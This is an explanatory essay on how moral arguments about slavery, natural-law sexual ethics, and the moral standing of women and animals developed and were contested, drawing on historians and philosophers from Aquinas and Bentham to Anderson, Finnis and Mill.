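The polygamy example is strong because Fuller had to accept its conclusion. But Wayland asked his readers to put a general principle above several explicit verses, and many distrusted that way of reading. The historian Mark Noll, in *The Civil War as a Theological Crisis* (2006), argues that most American Protestants, North and South, believed that any honest person could open the Bible and see what it meant. By that standard, slavery's defenders had the easier task, since they could simply quote verses. When some abolitionists appealed to the Bible's spirit against its letter, or said that a Bible that supported slavery deserved no respect, they confirmed the suspicion that opposing slavery meant giving up scripture.

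Noll also notes that the slaves in Leviticus and Paul's letters were generally not Africans. If those passages justified slavery, they also justified enslaving white people, which hardly any American wanted. The restriction to Black people came from beliefs about race that most white readers on both sides of the debate brought to the text, not from its plain reading. A few critics pointed this out, with little effect. Noll remarks that the Union generals Grant and Sherman eventually settled the dispute over what the Bible meant.

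Some defenders were less certain about slavery than their sermons suggest. Christianity Today's *An Uncertain Trumpet* describes Southern ministers who thought slavery more Christian than free labour but also thought it needed radical reform and might not last. According to his fellow minister Benjamin Morgan Palmer, Thornwell was drafting a plan for gradual emancipation shortly before the war, which he hoped would prevent secession.

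### Anderson on the failure of argument

In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues from disputes like this one that the methods moral philosophers rely on mostly failed to correct the people who defended slavery. Abolitionists appealed to very general principles, such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God. Slave-owners accepted the principles and disputed what followed from them, as Thornwell did.

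They also asked slave-owners to imagine themselves as slaves. Woolman and Montesquieu had done the same. Montesquieu doubted that any Frenchman who wanted slavery in France would agree to draw lots to decide who would be a slave. But a slave-owner could admit that he would hate to be a slave and still reject the comparison, if he believed that Black people were suited to slavery and he was not.

Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either. A Southern minister believed that God had ordained some people to rule others, that the Bible permits slavery, and that Black people could not manage on their own. Many white abolitionists held some of these beliefs too. The minister's judgements about particular slaves fitted his principles, so the method gave him little reason to revise the judgements or the principles.

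Anderson argues that power over others distorts people's moral reasoning, usually without their noticing. In the Examining Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she gives the example of Condorcet. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, because anything less violated their rights. He agreed that slavery violated the rights of slaves, but was prepared to leave many of them enslaved for decades. The principle was the same in both cases, so she infers that something else explains the difference.

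Anderson's remedy is what she calls contention, which is action by the oppressed, such as escapes, strikes, boycotts and revolts, that makes it hard for the powerful to carry on as before. Contention also provides evidence. Anderson notes that slaves steadily escaped to the North, while no comparable number of free workers went South to become slaves. This was evidence against Southern writers' claim that slaves were happier than Northern factory workers.

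That evidence is very good against the claim that slaves were content. Its bearing on Thornwell's view is less clear, since he could have granted that slaves wanted to be free and still held that God permitted their masters to keep them. Anderson can reply that moral rules are principles that everyone living under them could accept, so a mass refusal to accept slavery counts directly against slavery. But this theory of morality is contested, and Thornwell would have rejected it.

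In 1861 hundreds of thousands of white Southerners also organised, and they went to war to show that they would not accept the end of slavery. If mass resistance is evidence, we need a reason to discount theirs. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it, and trusting the change more if that process reduced bias. On this account, the slaves' resistance corrected a bias that came from power, while the slave-owners' resistance protected one. This seems right, but it requires first judging which side held unaccountable power, and the slave-owners would have said that Washington did.

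### What Cugoano, Walker and Douglass argued

Black abolitionists attacked several premises that white critics of slavery had let stand. Ottobah Cugoano, who was kidnapped as a boy from what is now Ghana, published *Thoughts and Sentiments* in London in 1787. He admitted that Africans had sold him, but answered that there would be no sellers if there were no buyers. Anyone who holds a man without his agreement, he wrote, robs him every day. On this view, neither the passage of time nor a buyer's good faith, which had protected many owners under Molina's rule, can make a stolen man a lawful slave. Cugoano concluded that a slave has a duty to escape if he can. He called for an end to slavery as well as the slave trade, and wanted Britain to send warships to stop the slavers.

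David Walker, who sold clothes in Boston, addressed his *Appeal* (1829) to Black readers. Jefferson had argued that Roman slaves often became distinguished scholars, so the lack of such scholars among American slaves must come from nature. Walker replied that a Roman slave could buy his freedom and then rise as far as his talents allowed, while American laws obstructed both. This is the argument from the effects of slavery, except that Walker did not infer that his readers should wait until someone had made them fit for freedom. He told them that it was permissible to kill in self-defence. He also quoted the Declaration of Independence to white Americans and asked whether they understood their own language. Southern states passed laws to keep the pamphlet out.

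Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, came close to Anderson's conclusion. In a speech in Rochester on 5 July 1852, he declined to prove that a slave is a man, because slaveholders already admitted it. Virginia, he said, punished seventy-two crimes with death if a Black man committed them and only two if a white man did, and nobody holds an animal responsible for crimes. Southern states also made it illegal to teach slaves to read, but had no such laws about cattle. Douglass added that every man alive knows slavery is wrong *for him*. In a way, the table-turning argument had already succeeded, but slaveholders had declined to draw the conclusion. He told his audience that the time called for scorching irony rather than convincing argument, and five years later he said that power concedes nothing without a demand.

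This kind of irony is still an argument. Douglass used premises that slaveholders had written into their own statutes, which is about as close to a refutation as moral argument gets. But he doubted that a refutation would move anyone who profited from ignoring it.

### Why Britain, and why in the 1780s?

Anderson's thesis assumes that the defenders of slavery were in moral error and needed correcting. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Agnes Tam denies that moral error was the main obstacle in Britain. Tam argues that the British public already knew slavery was evil when the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade began its campaign in 1787. The merchants who defended the trade in Parliament mostly avoided questions of justice and talked about commerce. The public tolerated slavery because they saw national prosperity and the sanctity of property as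 part of British greatness, and they expected one another to support it.

On her account, the abolitionists changed what a good Briton was supposed to think. They called the trade a national sin, described the planters as colonials and made freedom from arbitrary power the essence of being British. A 1772 court ruling helped them. Lord Mansfield ruled only that a master could not force a slave out of England, but many people thought he had said that English law did not recognise slavery. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade. Most of them were white Britons, so Tam doubts that the campaign fits Anderson's picture of the oppressed confronting the powerful. Black abolitionists such as Cugoano were a small minority with more radical aims.

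The difficulty lies in Tam's evidence for what people believed beforehand. She quotes Robert Bisset, a Scottish writer, who recalled in 1805 that during earlier struggles for English liberty "no opponent of arbitrary power ever questioned the justice of Negro slavery". If he was even roughly right, many Britons had seen no moral problem in slavery, rather than privately condemning it and keeping quiet out of patriotism. Like Seneca in his letter, they may have felt uneasy about the cruelty without concluding that owning people was wrong. Tam herself accepts that moral argument and resistance by slaves worked alongside the appeal to honour.

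People had condemned slavery before 1787, so the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why uneasiness about it turned into a campaign. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he finds the answer in the American Revolution and its aftermath. During the quarrel, both sides used slavery against each other. The colonists complained that Parliament was making slaves of them, British writers asked why slave-drivers talked so much about liberty, and the Americans replied that British ships brought the slaves. Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that after Britain lost the war, a campaign against the slave trade gave Britons a way to prove their virtue, and a small group of Quakers and Anglican evangelicals was ready to lead it.

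This explanation fits well with Tam's, and it makes abolition look rather accidental. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Brown about the book, notes that people in many civilisations questioned slavery but only one lasting movement against it succeeded, and takes this as a sign that abolition was not inevitable. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because once the British movement existed, its ideas and navy reached most of the world within a century, so nobody can know whether a second movement would have arisen without it.

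Nigel Pleasants argues in *Moral Argument Is Not Enough* (2010) that the considerations against slavery had been available all along, but could not have much effect until people saw a workable alternative to slave labour. Bernard Williams said something similar about the Greeks. By the 1780s Britons could see that their own rich country ran on wage labour, and Adam Smith had argued in 1776 that the work of free men is cheaper in the end. Pleasants' condition also helps explain why writers in the American South, such as Thornwell, put so much effort into arguing that free labour was cruel and about to collapse.

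But the condition is not sufficient. The historian Seymour Drescher has shown that slavery was still profitable in the sugar islands when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Free labour was untried there. Britons could see it in Lancashire, but nobody knew whether it would work in Jamaica, and the planters said it would not.

All these writers are explaining very few cases, which is a bigger problem for Anderson than for the others because her conclusion is the most general. Her main example in the 2015 paper is the United States. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014), a lecture, also discusses Haiti and Jamaica, but all three societies were part of the single system of Atlantic slavery. They traded with one another, read the same pamphlets and feared the same revolts, so they are hardly independent tests. Slaves had also resisted for millennia, as in Spartacus's revolt, without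 persuading anyone to abolish slavery. And children gained laws against factory labour in the nineteenth century mostly through the efforts of adults, so a group does not always have to resist on a large scale before others recognise its claims.

Haiti best supports her argument. Slaves there rose in 1791, forced the French to abolish slavery in the colony two years later, and defeated the army that Napoleon sent to regain control. But the revolt also set back the British abolitionist campaign, because members of Parliament blamed abolitionists for encouraging revolts. Jamaica gives more mixed support. After tens of thousands of slaves rebelled there at the end of 1831, many in London decided that slavery had become too dangerous to keep, and Parliament abolished it in most of the empire in 1833. The Act made most of the freed adults work for their old masters for several more years as "apprentices",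 on the theory that they had to learn how to be free. It also paid the owners £20 million for the loss of their property but gave the slaves no compensation.

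## How did natural-law arguments about sex last, and who rejects them now?

The principle that sexual acts closed to procreation are wrong by nature has been only partly rejected. Hardly anyone still defends slavery, but the Catholic Church and a number of able philosophers still defend this principle. Thomas Aquinas set out its standard form in the thirteenth century, and for almost five hundred years hardly anyone attacked it in print.

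### From the purpose of semen to the wrongness of an act

Aquinas makes the argument in his *Summa contra Gentiles* and again in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 English edition). Put together, it goes roughly as follows:

1. It is good for a thing to reach its proper end and bad for it to be diverted from that end. This holds for every part of a person's body and everything he does.
2. The body gets rid of sweat and urine because it has no use for them. Semen is different, because the human race needs it in order to continue.
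3. Children who are born but not looked after will die, so the end of semen is to beget children who can then be brought up.
4. Someone who emits semen in a way that cannot lead to conception diverts it from this end, which is contrary to the human good.
5. If he does this on purpose, he sins.

Aquinas thinks people can enjoy sex, like food, without sin if they do so in due order. He borrows the comparison from Augustine, who says that sex does for the human race what food does for one man. But because the survival of the race depends on sex, Aquinas thinks due order matters more for sex than for food.

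In *The Species of Lust*, a later question of the same work, he lists the acts that violate this order: masturbation, sex with animals, sex between two men or two women, and intercourse in the wrong manner, even between husband and wife. He calls these the worst kind of lust, worse than incest, adultery or rape. He is ranking them only as sins of lust. Rape is also an injustice, so he could still say that a rapist does more wrong overall. He considers the objection that these acts, unlike rape, injure nobody, and answers that they injure God, who set up the order of nature. Most people today would regard the ranking as a counterexample to his argument, but it does not seem to have bothered his medieval readers.

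### Sterile couples, acrobats and monks

The argument seems to condemn intercourse between a married couple who know they are sterile, because it cannot produce a child. Aquinas considers the case of a barren woman and replies that conception fails there only by accident. In his view, an act is unnatural if it is of a kind that cannot lead to conception, whoever does it. A sterile couple do the same kind of thing as fertile couples, so they do nothing wrong.

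This reply works well enough for a woman made sterile by illness. It is less convincing for a woman who is past menopause or already pregnant, because these conditions are regular features of human nature and hardly accidents. A natural-law theorist can say that the kind of act depends on what the couple do, not on their age or condition, but then needs a reason for sorting acts this way. If we also sorted them by the people involved, intercourse after menopause would be a kind of act that never leads to conception, just as sex between two men is.

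The Christian writers Clement of Alexandria and Ambrose both condemned sex during pregnancy, though later theologians generally allowed it if it did not endanger the child.

Aquinas also condemns people by appealing to the kind of act they perform. He thinks sex outside marriage is wrong because a child needs a father, which suggests an exception for a man who provides for his child, or for a woman rich enough to raise one alone. *The Species of Lust* rules out these exceptions on the ground that law follows what generally happens, not what can happen in a particular case. This is consistent with what he says about the barren woman, but it means that no individual couple can be a counterexample.

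The premise about body parts also faces counterexamples. People chew gum, and acrobats walk on their hands. Aquinas admits that walking on one's hands does little harm to the human good. Wasting semen is different, he says, because it prevents a human being from coming into existence, which makes it the worst sin after murder. The biology of his time made this more plausible than it sounds now. He followed Aristotle in thinking that semen contains the active power that forms a child out of matter supplied by the mother, and nobody had seen a mammal's egg until 1827. Even so, an argument about wasted semen does not explain what is wrong with sex between two women, which he also condemns.

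His answer about the acrobat also changes the argument. Using a body part for something other than its purpose is now wrong only if it also seriously harms the species. But a single act of masturbation does not harm the species, and monks and nuns contribute no more to its survival than the people Aquinas condemns. He held that the duty to have children falls on mankind as a whole, so some people may abstain. A critic can use the same reasoning to excuse people who have sex without procreating. Aquinas would reply that monks leave their organs unused while these people misuse theirs, and that misuse is worse. This reply depends on the claim that misusing a body part is wrong in itself, which the acrobat example had put in doubt.

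Edward Feser, an American philosopher who still defends the traditional argument, has a better reply. He distinguishes using a faculty for something other than its end, which is harmless, from using it while actively frustrating its end. Someone who chews gum does the first, and someone who makes himself vomit after a meal so he can eat another does the second. The distinction deals with most of the easy counterexamples, but it is harder to apply to a mother who expresses milk to relieve sore breasts and pours it down the sink. She seems to use a faculty and frustrate its end, yet nobody thinks she does wrong.

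### Why so few people objected in public

Aquinas had stated several of these objections himself, but few later writers pressed them. Critics had almost no respected author to cite in support. Plato had called sex between men contrary to nature in his *Laws*. The Protestant reformers rejected much of Aquinas but kept this part of his conclusion. Kant argued in 1797 that masturbation was in one respect worse than suicide.

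Disagreeing was also dangerous. England made sodomy a capital crime in 1533. In 1749 Thomas Cannon published a pamphlet in London arguing that "unnatural desire" is a contradiction in terms, since people's desires come from their natural bodies. The authorities prosecuted the printer, and Cannon fled abroad. No copy is known to survive, and scholars can read only the long passages quoted in the indictment.

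The better-known critics of the eighteenth century objected mainly to the punishment for sodomy. Montesquieu and Beccaria, an Italian reformer of criminal law, both thought the laws against it were open to abuse. But Montesquieu wanted society to suppress the practice, and Voltaire called it an outrage against nature. Condorcet wrote in a note to Voltaire's works that nonviolent sodomy infringes nobody's rights and should not be a matter for the criminal law, but he called it a low and disgusting vice. France dropped the crime from its penal code in 1791. England kept hanging about two men a year for sodomy in the three decades after 1806, while executions for every other capital crime fell sharply, according to The New Republic's *The Improlific Appetite*.

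### Bentham's drawer

Jeremy Bentham went much further than these critics, but in private. He wrote *Offences Against One's Self* in about 1785, after what he describes as years of looking for a good reason to punish sex between men as severely as European countries did. He believed that only harm could justify punishment, so he looked for harm that sex between men caused.

Bentham finds that sex between men does no harm to the two men, since both are willing, and if one of them is not, the offence is a kind of rape. He finds that nobody else has anything to fear from it either. Montesquieu had said that the practice makes men weak, but Bentham answers that the Greeks and Romans practised it openly and were famous soldiers. He takes more seriously the objection that it might rob women of husbands, but he argues that men would still want children, family alliances and a companion for life.

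Bentham also considers the claim that sodomy reduces the population, which is close to Aquinas's worry about the species. He replies that the food supply limits population, and that less than a hundredth of men's sexual activity would be enough to maintain it. Celibacy would end the human race if everyone practised it, so if concern for population justified burning sodomites, he argues, monks ought to be "roasted alive by a slow fire".

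Bentham challenges the word "unnatural" by supposing that men were free to choose and as many chose men as chose women. Both tastes would then be natural, and they would differ only in that the human race needs one of them. The human race does not need music either, so being unnecessary does not make a taste unnatural. He thinks the real motive for punishment is disgust. He admits that disgusted people suffer real pain and counts it as a harm. But this pain rests on prejudice, which argument might reduce, and if it justified punishment, Protestants could not complain when the Portuguese burned Jews.

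The essay would not have refuted Aquinas on its own. Most of it shows that the acts do no harm, but Aquinas had answered that they wrong God. The joke about monks is more damaging because it starts from something Catholics believed, and they would have had to explain why misusing an organ is wrong when nothing bad comes of it. Bentham calls the taste an abomination and a depravity throughout the essay. He may have meant it, or he may have been writing for readers who thought so. The New Republic notes that he later replaced these terms with a neutral phrase, "the improlific appetite".

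Bentham kept writing about the subject until the 1820s but never published any of it. Philip Schofield, who edits his collected works, writes in *Gloomy terrors or the most intense pleasure?* (2014) that Bentham thought publishing would ruin his reputation. Even an open mind on the subject was enough to start rumours about a man, and Bentham probably also feared that publishing would harm his other legal reforms. The New York Review of Books dates the first printed extracts to 1931. His 1785 essay was published in 1978, eleven years after England adopted the reform it argued for, and an authoritative edition of the later writings followed in 2014.

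### How the churches divided over contraception

Contraception is also wrong under Aquinas's principle, because it deliberately makes intercourse infertile. All the main churches agreed until 1930. At the 1908 Lambeth Conference, Anglican bishops called birth control "demoralizing" and "hostile", as quoted in Time, and they condemned it again in 1920.

In 1930 the Anglican bishops at the Lambeth Conference changed their minds about contraception. *Morals Must Direct*, a newspaper report from that year, prints most of their resolution. It keeps abstinence as the primary method for couples who feel a clear moral obligation to limit their family, but allows other methods, used in the light of Christian principles, if they also have a morally sound reason for not abstaining. The resolution passed by 193 votes to 67, and EBSCO describes it as the first time a Christian group had spoken publicly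 in favour of contraception.

The bishops did not refute the old argument. The committee behind the resolution admitted that a very strong tradition was against it, but did not accept the tradition as final. The birth rate in England and Wales had fallen by more than half since the 1870s, so a great many churchgoers must already have been limiting their families. *The Lambeth Report Resolution 15* reports that the losing side tried to reduce the resolution to a statement that the conference "passes no condemnation". It also quotes an opponent who considered contraception morally worse than fornication and adultery, much as Aquinas had.

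Pope Pius XI replied on the last day of 1930 with the encyclical *Casti Connubii*, which repeated that spouses who deliberately deprive intercourse of its power to create life sin against nature. He also confirmed that they may have intercourse when age or timing makes conception impossible. In 1951 Pius XII allowed couples with serious reasons to deliberately restrict intercourse to infertile days. This made the position harder to defend, because the exception for sterile couples now covered people who were trying not to conceive. Defenders answered that these couples only abstain on some days and do not alter the acts they perform. Critics thought the difference between timing intercourse and taking a pill was too small to make one permissible and the other a sin.

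In 1963 John XXIII appointed a small commission to study birth control. His successor Paul VI enlarged it to about seventy members, including married couples, doctors and bishops. In 1966 a large majority of its theologians concluded that contraception is not wrong in itself, and the bishops on the commission agreed by nine votes to three, with three abstentions. The majority argued that a marriage as a whole should be open to children, but that each act of intercourse need not be. They also argued that God gave people reason so that they could shape nature responsibly, and that the Church had already accepted that spouses may plan their families.

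Natural law is supposed to be knowable by reason, but the minority theologians admitted in their reply that the commission would not have been necessary if they had clear and convincing arguments from reason alone. They treated the principle's long survival as better evidence for it than any argument philosophers had produced. They argued that the Holy Spirit would not have allowed the Church to impose such a heavy burden on people for centuries by mistake. They added that if the Church changed its teaching, it would have to admit that the Spirit had been with the Anglicans in 1930.

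Paul VI sided with the minority. In *Humanae Vitae* (1968) he taught that every marital act must remain open to new life, because God has joined its two meanings, the union of the spouses and procreation, and people may not separate them. He said he could not accept the commission's conclusions because its members had not agreed and some of their proposals departed from the Church's constant teaching. Hundreds of Catholic theologians publicly dissented.

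The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who supported the Pope, warned in a lecture published in 1972 that accepting contraception would lead to other concessions. She asked what could be wrong with other infertile sexual acts, including those between people of the same sex, if a couple may deliberately make intercourse infertile. She meant this as a reason to keep the ban on contraception, but many people who already used contraception saw a reason to drop the other bans.

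### Wolfenden, Devlin and Hart

England changed its law on homosexuality without having to settle whether homosexual acts were wrong. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden, a university vice-chancellor, recommended by twelve votes to one that private sex between consenting men over twenty-one should no longer be a crime. The committee said it did not condone such acts, but it argued that the law should protect people from harm and offence, and that there must be a realm of private morality that is, "in brief and crude terms, not the law's business".

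A natural-law theorist could accept this, since Aquinas says that human law should forbid only the more serious vices, chiefly those that hurt other people. A committee of English Catholics appointed by the Archbishop of Westminster had advised Wolfenden to decriminalise private acts between adults, while insisting that they were sins.

Patrick Devlin, a High Court judge, attacked the committee's reasoning in a 1959 lecture. He argued that shared morals hold a society together as well as its government does, so it may use the law against immorality just as it does against treason. He said a judge should identify those morals by asking what an ordinary reasonable person would think after discussion. If such people feel real disgust at a practice rather than mere dislike, he argued, society may be entitled to suppress it.

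H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, replied that Devlin had no evidence that changes in sexual morality make societies collapse. He compared the idea to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality causes earthquakes. If Devlin meant that a society is identical to its current morality, Hart argued, then any change in moral opinion would absurdly count as the destruction of that society. Hart also asked why the majority's disgust should settle anything, since the majority might be ignorant or superstitious. Bentham had made almost the same point in a manuscript that hardly anyone had read.

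Hart is usually thought to have won, and Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967. Devlin had by then signed a letter to *The Times* supporting the reform. But the debate did little to test Aquinas's moral principle, because it was about what the state may punish. Devlin relied on what ordinary people felt, not on the purpose of the sexual organs, and Hart did not need to show that homosexual acts were morally innocent.

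Moral opinion changed later, and for less clear-cut reasons. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported in 1957 that experts could not distinguish gay men's personality test results from other men's, and in 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder. Neither development bears directly on natural law, since Aquinas had not argued that the acts were a symptom of illness. Many more people also began to say openly that they were gay. Their friends and relatives could then compare the principle with couples they knew, and many judged that it was wrong about those couples.

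### Finnis and George on marriage

Some of the best modern defenders of the conclusion have given up Aquinas's argument, at least as most people understand it. Germain Grisez, an American philosopher who helped the minority on the papal commission, argued in 1964 that an organ's function does not by itself determine what is right or wrong. John Finnis at Oxford and Robert George at Princeton developed his alternative, which philosophers call the new natural law.

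Finnis and George begin with basic goods, which are things worth having for their own sake, such as life, knowledge and friendship. They count marriage among these goods. Marriage, they say, unites two people completely, including their bodies, because a person is a living body and not a mind that merely uses one. They argue that touching is not enough for this. The organs of a single body are united because they work together for the good of the whole. A human being can digest food or pump blood alone but cannot reproduce alone, and in intercourse a man and a woman act together as a single reproductive unit. They think only this kind of act makes a couple literally one flesh.

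On their view, people who perform any other sexual act do not unite in this way. They use their bodies as instruments for pleasure or a feeling of closeness, which separates the self from the body and so damages a basic good. This rules out contraception, masturbation, and oral or anal sex to orgasm, for married couples as well as gay ones. Intercourse between sterile spouses is again allowed, because it is an act of the reproductive kind even though it cannot lead to conception.

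Stephen Macedo, a political theorist at Princeton, thinks the exemption for sterile couples makes the argument inconsistent. Couples who know they are sterile have sex for pleasure and to express their love, he argues, and committed gay couples have it for the same reasons. George and his co-author Gerard Bradley replied that spouses should have sex in order to be united as spouses, which sterile spouses can still do, and should not treat it as a means to pleasure or even to children.

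Andrew Koppelman, an American law professor, asks how an infertile couple can be united in reproduction if they cannot reproduce. He says a sterile person's organs are no more fit for generation than an unloaded gun is fit for shooting. George and his colleagues answer that a gun has only the purposes people give it, while a natural organ keeps its function even when it fails, just as a diseased stomach is still a digestive organ. This is correct as a way of classifying organs, but the argument depends on an actual biological union between two people, and it is hard to see how organs that cannot do their joint work create one. Aristotle, whom natural lawyers generally respect, said that an eye that cannot see is an eye only in name.

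John Corvino, a philosopher who has long debated these questions with opponents of gay marriage, objects to the natural-law account of gay sex. Gay couples say sex expresses and deepens their affection, and he sees no reason to believe them less than anyone else. Finnis would say they are sincere but mistaken, because an experience of intimacy is not the same as a real union.

Another case is a husband whose spinal injury makes intercourse impossible, but who can still give his wife sexual pleasure in other ways. The new natural lawyers have to say that it would be wrong for the couple to seek orgasm this way for the rest of their marriage. Most people would take that as a counterexample, but Finnis and George accept the conclusion and do not think it refutes their view.

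George and Bradley concede that nobody can prove that marriage, as they describe it, is valuable in itself. They say people must simply come to see that it is, and their critics do not. The two sides now have few shared premises left to argue from, and neither has used such premises to refute the other, although the critics have shown how much a person must accept to hold George and Bradley's view.

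### Who holds which view today

Catholic teaching has not changed. The Catechism calls homosexual acts "intrinsically disordered" and contrary to the natural law, because they close sex to the gift of life, and it condemns contraception as intrinsically evil. It also says that Catholics must treat gay people with respect and avoid unjust discrimination against them. Since December 2023 the Vatican has allowed priests to give informal blessings to same-sex couples, but the document that permits this repeats that only a man and a woman can marry. In an interview published in September 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he thought the Church's doctrine on sexuality was highly unlikely to change in the near future.

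Many Catholics disagree with their Church, especially about contraception. In a 2024 Pew survey of American Catholics, 83 per cent said the Church should allow birth control, and a little over half said it should recognise the marriages of gay couples. Gallup found in 2024 that about nine in ten Americans considered birth control morally acceptable. The share who said the same of gay and lesbian relations rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 64 per cent in 2023 and was still there in 2025.

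Opinion elsewhere varies widely. In a 2019 Pew survey of thirty-four countries, 94 per cent of Swedes said society should accept homosexuality, compared with 9 per cent of Indonesians and 7 per cent of Nigerians. More than sixty countries still criminalise sex between men.

Much of this opposition does not come from natural law. The Lambeth Conference of Anglican bishops began to allow contraception in 1930, but in 1998 it voted 526 to 70 that homosexual practice is incompatible with scripture. In a 2013 Pew survey of forty countries, the median share of people who called homosexuality morally unacceptable was 59 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for contraception. Both are wrong under Aquinas's principle, so most people who disapprove of homosexuality must have some other reason.

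## Why were women and animals denied full moral standing for so long?

Aquinas ranked living things by their nature. He placed men above women because he thought men had more reason, and all humans above animals because he thought animals had none. Most people now reject his view of women but still live by something close to his view of animals, though many philosophers have abandoned it.

A being has moral standing if its interests count morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering we have some reason to avoid for the animal's sake, whatever the effects on others. Aquinas thought animals had no such claim on people. He wrote that a man who kills his neighbour's ox sins by damaging the neighbour's property, not by killing the ox. He never said anything like this about women, and a man who killed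 his wife wronged her and committed murder.

Women mainly lacked equal authority. With few exceptions they could not govern, preach or sit as judges, and for centuries an English wife could not own most kinds of property or make a contract. A person can have little authority and still have full moral standing, as a seven-year-old does. But treating women as children for life made it easier to discount their interests. Until 1790 an English court could have a woman burned for killing her husband, which the law treated as a kind of treason, while it treated a man's killing of his wife as the lesser crime of murder.

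### Aristotle on women's deliberation

Aristotle ranked the members of a household by their ability to deliberate, or work out what to do. He says that a slave cannot deliberate at all, a child cannot yet do it properly, and a woman can, but her deliberation lacks authority. Nielsen (2015), in *The Constitution of the Soul*, calls this claim about women puzzling and contentious. Part of the puzzle is what sort of authority he meant. He may have thought that women reach sound conclusions and then let their feelings overrule them, but he gives no evidence for this psychological claim in *Politics*. Or he may have meant that men do not listen to what women conclude, but then his argument would be circular, because it would use men's existing power over women to justify that power.

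He also says that a husband governs his wife as a statesman governs fellow citizens, except that husband and wife do not take turns ruling, as citizens do. He adds that the male is by nature fitter to command, apart from cases that go against nature. This allowance makes the claim hard to refute, in much the same way as his theory of natural slavery. If a critic pointed to a shrewd woman married to a fool, Aristotle could agree that she was shrewd and call her an exception.

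Aristotle claimed that men naturally rule women, but he relied on this claim more than he defended it. When he argued that some people are slaves by nature, he cited men's rule over women as a familiar example of natural rule. The opponents of slavery whose views he reports do not seem to have questioned the example.

Aquinas adopted the claim that men have more of the discernment of reason and concluded that women are naturally subject to them. He also cited defective reason as grounds for rejecting the testimony of women in court, along with that of children and the insane. But he believed that women have rational souls and are made in God's image, so his premise about reason could lower a woman's authority without taking away her moral standing.

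The appeal to women's nature persisted in modern law. In 1873 the United States Supreme Court let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a licence to practise law. Justice Joseph Bradley wrote that women's natural timidity and delicacy made them unfit for many occupations. Bradwell had already passed the bar examination and edited a successful legal newspaper. Bradley argued that society must base its rules on the general constitution of things and not on such exceptions. Aquinas had dealt with the rich woman who could raise a child alone in the same way.

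### From Christine de Pizan to Wollstonecraft

Christine de Pizan, a widow who supported her family by writing for the French court, begins *The Book of the City of Ladies* (1405) by asking how much weight the agreement of learned men deserves. She has been reading a book that attacks women, and she finds nothing in her own character or in the women she knows to support it. But so many famous authors have said the same that she decides she must be mistaken. Lady Reason then appears, scolds her for trusting other people's opinions over what she knows, and points out that the greatest philosophers have contradicted one another.

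Reason adds that girls would learn just as well as boys if their parents sent them to school too. Critics of slavery later used a version of this argument, that people seem inferior because of how they are treated. Christine still accepted that God had given men and women different roles, and that women should not plead in court. She ended by telling wives to accept their subjection, even to cruel husbands.

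François Poulain de la Barre had studied theology in Paris before he discovered Descartes, who taught that the mind is distinct from the body. In *On the Equality of the Two Sexes* (1673), Poulain concluded that the mind has no sex. He argued that women could therefore be professors, judges and even generals, and that only custom made the idea seem comic. He distrusted what men had written about women, because men were both judges and parties in the case. He allowed that men are usually stronger, but said that if strength entitled anyone to rule, animals would rule men.

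Poulain expected somebody to refute his argument for women's equality. Nobody did, so he published a mock refutation himself in 1675. He shared his opponents' premise that people are equal because they can all reason. Descartes thought animals had no minds, so an argument built on his philosophy could support women's equality with men while giving animals no moral standing.

Mary Astell, an English Tory, proposed a college for women in 1694. In a preface she added to *Some Reflections upon Marriage* in 1706, she asked why, if all men are born free, all women are born slaves. She was addressing the Whigs, who had driven out a king for ruling arbitrarily but thought a husband might rule his wife that way. It was a good argument against them, but it didn't help wives, because Astell also rejected the right to resist a king. She thought a wife had to obey her husband, and that a woman who could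 not accept this should stay single.

Mary Wollstonecraft argued in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) that women seemed frivolous because they were raised only to please men. She compared them to army officers, who also learned manners before anything else and were just as fond of dancing and fine clothes. She granted that men were naturally stronger and, as a group, might be meant to attain greater virtue, though not a different kind. She also expected most women to be wives and mothers first.

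In the first chapter of *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, Wollstonecraft wrote that reason raises human beings above animals, and that this is as obvious as a half being less than a whole. She also wanted schools to teach kindness to animals, partly because she thought boys who torment them easily grow into men who bully their wives, children and servants.

### Mill on an alternative nobody had tried

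Men had ruled women for so long that people treated the long history as an argument for male rule. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill agrees that the wide adoption of a practice can be some evidence that it is good, but only if people adopted it after trying the alternatives and comparing the results. As far as he knew, nobody had tried government by women, equality, or some mixture, so defenders of male rule could not claim that experience showed it was better.

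Nobody had chosen to subordinate women after thinking about what would be best for society. Mill argues in *The Subjection of Women* that men took control of women because women were physically weaker and men found them useful, and that the law later turned this fact into a right. Ten years earlier, in *On Liberty*, he had argued that an opinion could be trusted if it had survived open criticism. He now adds that people must also have been able to observe alternatives in practice, because otherwise a custom can survive any amount of discussion.

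Mill expected readers to reply that male rule is natural. He answered that by "unnatural" people usually mean only "uncustomary". Medieval nobles found it wholly natural to rule common people, and the people they ruled mostly agreed. Even when serfs and townsmen fought their lords, they asked for limits on the lords' power but never for a share in it.

Mill also argues that nobody can know what women are like by nature while everyone has seen them only in subjection. His case against excluding women by law does not depend on their doing as well as men, which by the same argument he cannot know. If women cannot do a job, he says, competition will keep them out without a law. He notes that the law shut women out of nearly every public office except the throne, and that a surprising number of the few women who reached it, such as Elizabeth I, had governed well.

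In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill answered the objection that women accepted their position by pointing out that many did not. In 1866 he had presented Parliament with a petition from about 1,500 women asking for the vote. He argued that other women accepted their position because men wanted willing subjects and had used the whole of women's education to produce them.

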